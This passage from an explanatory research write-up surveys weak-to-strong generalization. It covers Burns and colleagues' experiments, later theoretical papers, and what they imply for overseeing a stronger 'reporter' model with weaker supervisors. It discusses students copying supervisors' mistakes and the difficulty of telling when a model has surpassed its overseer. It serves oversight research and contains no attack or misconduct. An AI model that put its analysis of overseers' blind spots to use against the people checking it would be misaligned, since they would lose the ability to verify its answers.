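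Larger students also weren't reliably better. Burns and colleagues measured the performance gap between a supervisor and a student trained on true answers, and then how much of that gap the same student closed when trained on the supervisor's labels. On standard language tasks, this share rose with the student's size and was often above 50% for the largest. On chess puzzles, it fell as the student grew. Students trained to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred closed only about 10% of the gap.

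*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) also found that agreement with the supervisor fell as students grew, but with plain fine-tuning it fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Agreement on all examples is only a rough measure of imitation, because a student that knows the right answer should agree whenever the supervisor is right.

Burns and colleagues tried something close to a sequence of reporters on chess puzzles. A small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, with two intermediate models before the largest. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student, whereas it had levelled off when the smallest model taught the largest directly. Smaller steps helped only a little on language tasks in preliminary tests, and not at all on chatbot preferences. Each student learned from the previous model's labels and didn't inherit its internal method, so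 the experiment doesn't test whether small updates preserve honesty.

Students sometimes gave better answers early in training than later. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy on the true answers often rose at first, then fell before the student had seen every training example once. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment closed 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Researchers can't use this as a method, because finding that moment requires the true answers. Accuracy fell because the students were learning to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, which wouldn't happen with perfect labels.

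### Errors that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues compared random mistakes with exactly reproducible ones, and also tested several other kinds at equal accuracy. They flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions a strong model was least confident about, or the questions it was most confidently correct on. Results varied widely. For example, students learned the mistakes on the longest questions much faster than they learned the mistakes of a real weak model.

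Adding a loss term that rewarded students for confidence in their own answers reduced copying. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the share of the gap closed on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But in the test that included the weak label in the prompt, students trained with this term closed only 4.6% of the gap on average.

Human errors may be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's errors were for GPT-4. Language models become very good at predicting what people will say because they train on huge amounts of human writing, but they get no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of weaker models. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic. They found that larger models copied fewer of their overseer's errors, but a predictor whose model of people improves as it grows might copy more of them.

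They also point out that their students had probably seen similar questions, with answers, before the experiment began. To remove this advantage, they used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to label pictures for models that had been trained on images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, while a student built on one of these models reached 60.7% and a student built on a stronger one reached 64.2%. Students can therefore outperform their supervisor on a task they had not seen labelled before. However, the stronger student closed only 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy it reaches when trained on correct labels, compared with 57.8% for the weaker student.

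### Theories of what a student inherits

Later work has tried to explain these gains, mostly with models simple enough to analyse exactly. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study a student that can represent only some patterns. In the simplest case, with one supervisor, its squared error is

student's error = supervisor's error that the student can represent + A

where A is the error that would remain even with perfect labels. The student inherits the mistakes it can represent and filters out the others. It beats the supervisor if the error it filters out is greater than A. In one of their examples with several supervisors, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

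By this formula, a larger student can represent more patterns, which reduces A but also lets more of the supervisor's mistakes through. A student that could represent everything would reproduce the supervisor exactly. Burns and colleagues likewise expected perfect imitation if a student had unlimited weak labels. But their larger students imitated the supervisor less, probably because they began with useful concepts and had limited data from which to learn its mistakes. If so, more faulty labels would make imitation more likely, even if the student stayed the same size.

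*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested the role of shared knowledge in 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, using supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and students with 7 to 9 billion. According to Li and Cai's summary of the evidence, the gain from supervision depends on how well the supervisor's and student's knowledge complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. This could be a problem for an overseer whose AI helpers are copies of the predictor, because the reporter may be able to reproduce their mistakes easily.

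Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give a more favourable account of increasing the student's size. They find that a student is more likely to beat its supervisor if it learns the supervisor's posterior mean, roughly an average in which erratic mistakes cancel out. For one common measure of error, they show conditions under which making the student larger ensures that it learns this average. However, averaging doesn't remove mistakes the supervisor makes consistently.

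The same distinction appears in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), which examines whether a student's error can fall faster than its supervisor's as the amount of data grows. It can't if the supervisor is already tuned as well as possible. If the supervisor's error comes mostly from variance, meaning sensitivity to the particular data it learned from, a student of the right size with the right regularisation can always improve faster. If the error comes mostly from bias, meaning consistent mistakes, a student can do so only in some settings. In the best case, the student's error falls at the fastest possible rate even though the supervisor's never reaches zero. A fixed overseer therefore doesn't always limit a growing student, but the guarantee is weakest for consistent mistakes, which matter most here.

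The number of labels and the length of training matter too. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies students trained until they fit the supervisor's labels, and finds that both the number of labels and the student's width matter. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) cites experiments with image-processing networks in which stopping the student's training early gave better results when data was plentiful. Like the 2023 experiments, both papers deal with faulty labels. They don't compare two methods that fit perfect labels equally well but need different amounts of computation, so they can't supply values for a, b or g.

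Li and Cai's work bears on whether developers could tell that a reporter had surpassed its overseer. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students, but different true answers. In one world, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 3 points lower than the supervisor's. In the other, its error is 1 point higher. Developers can't work out which world they are in from unlabelled data, however much they have, so they need at least some correct labels that don't come from the supervisors.
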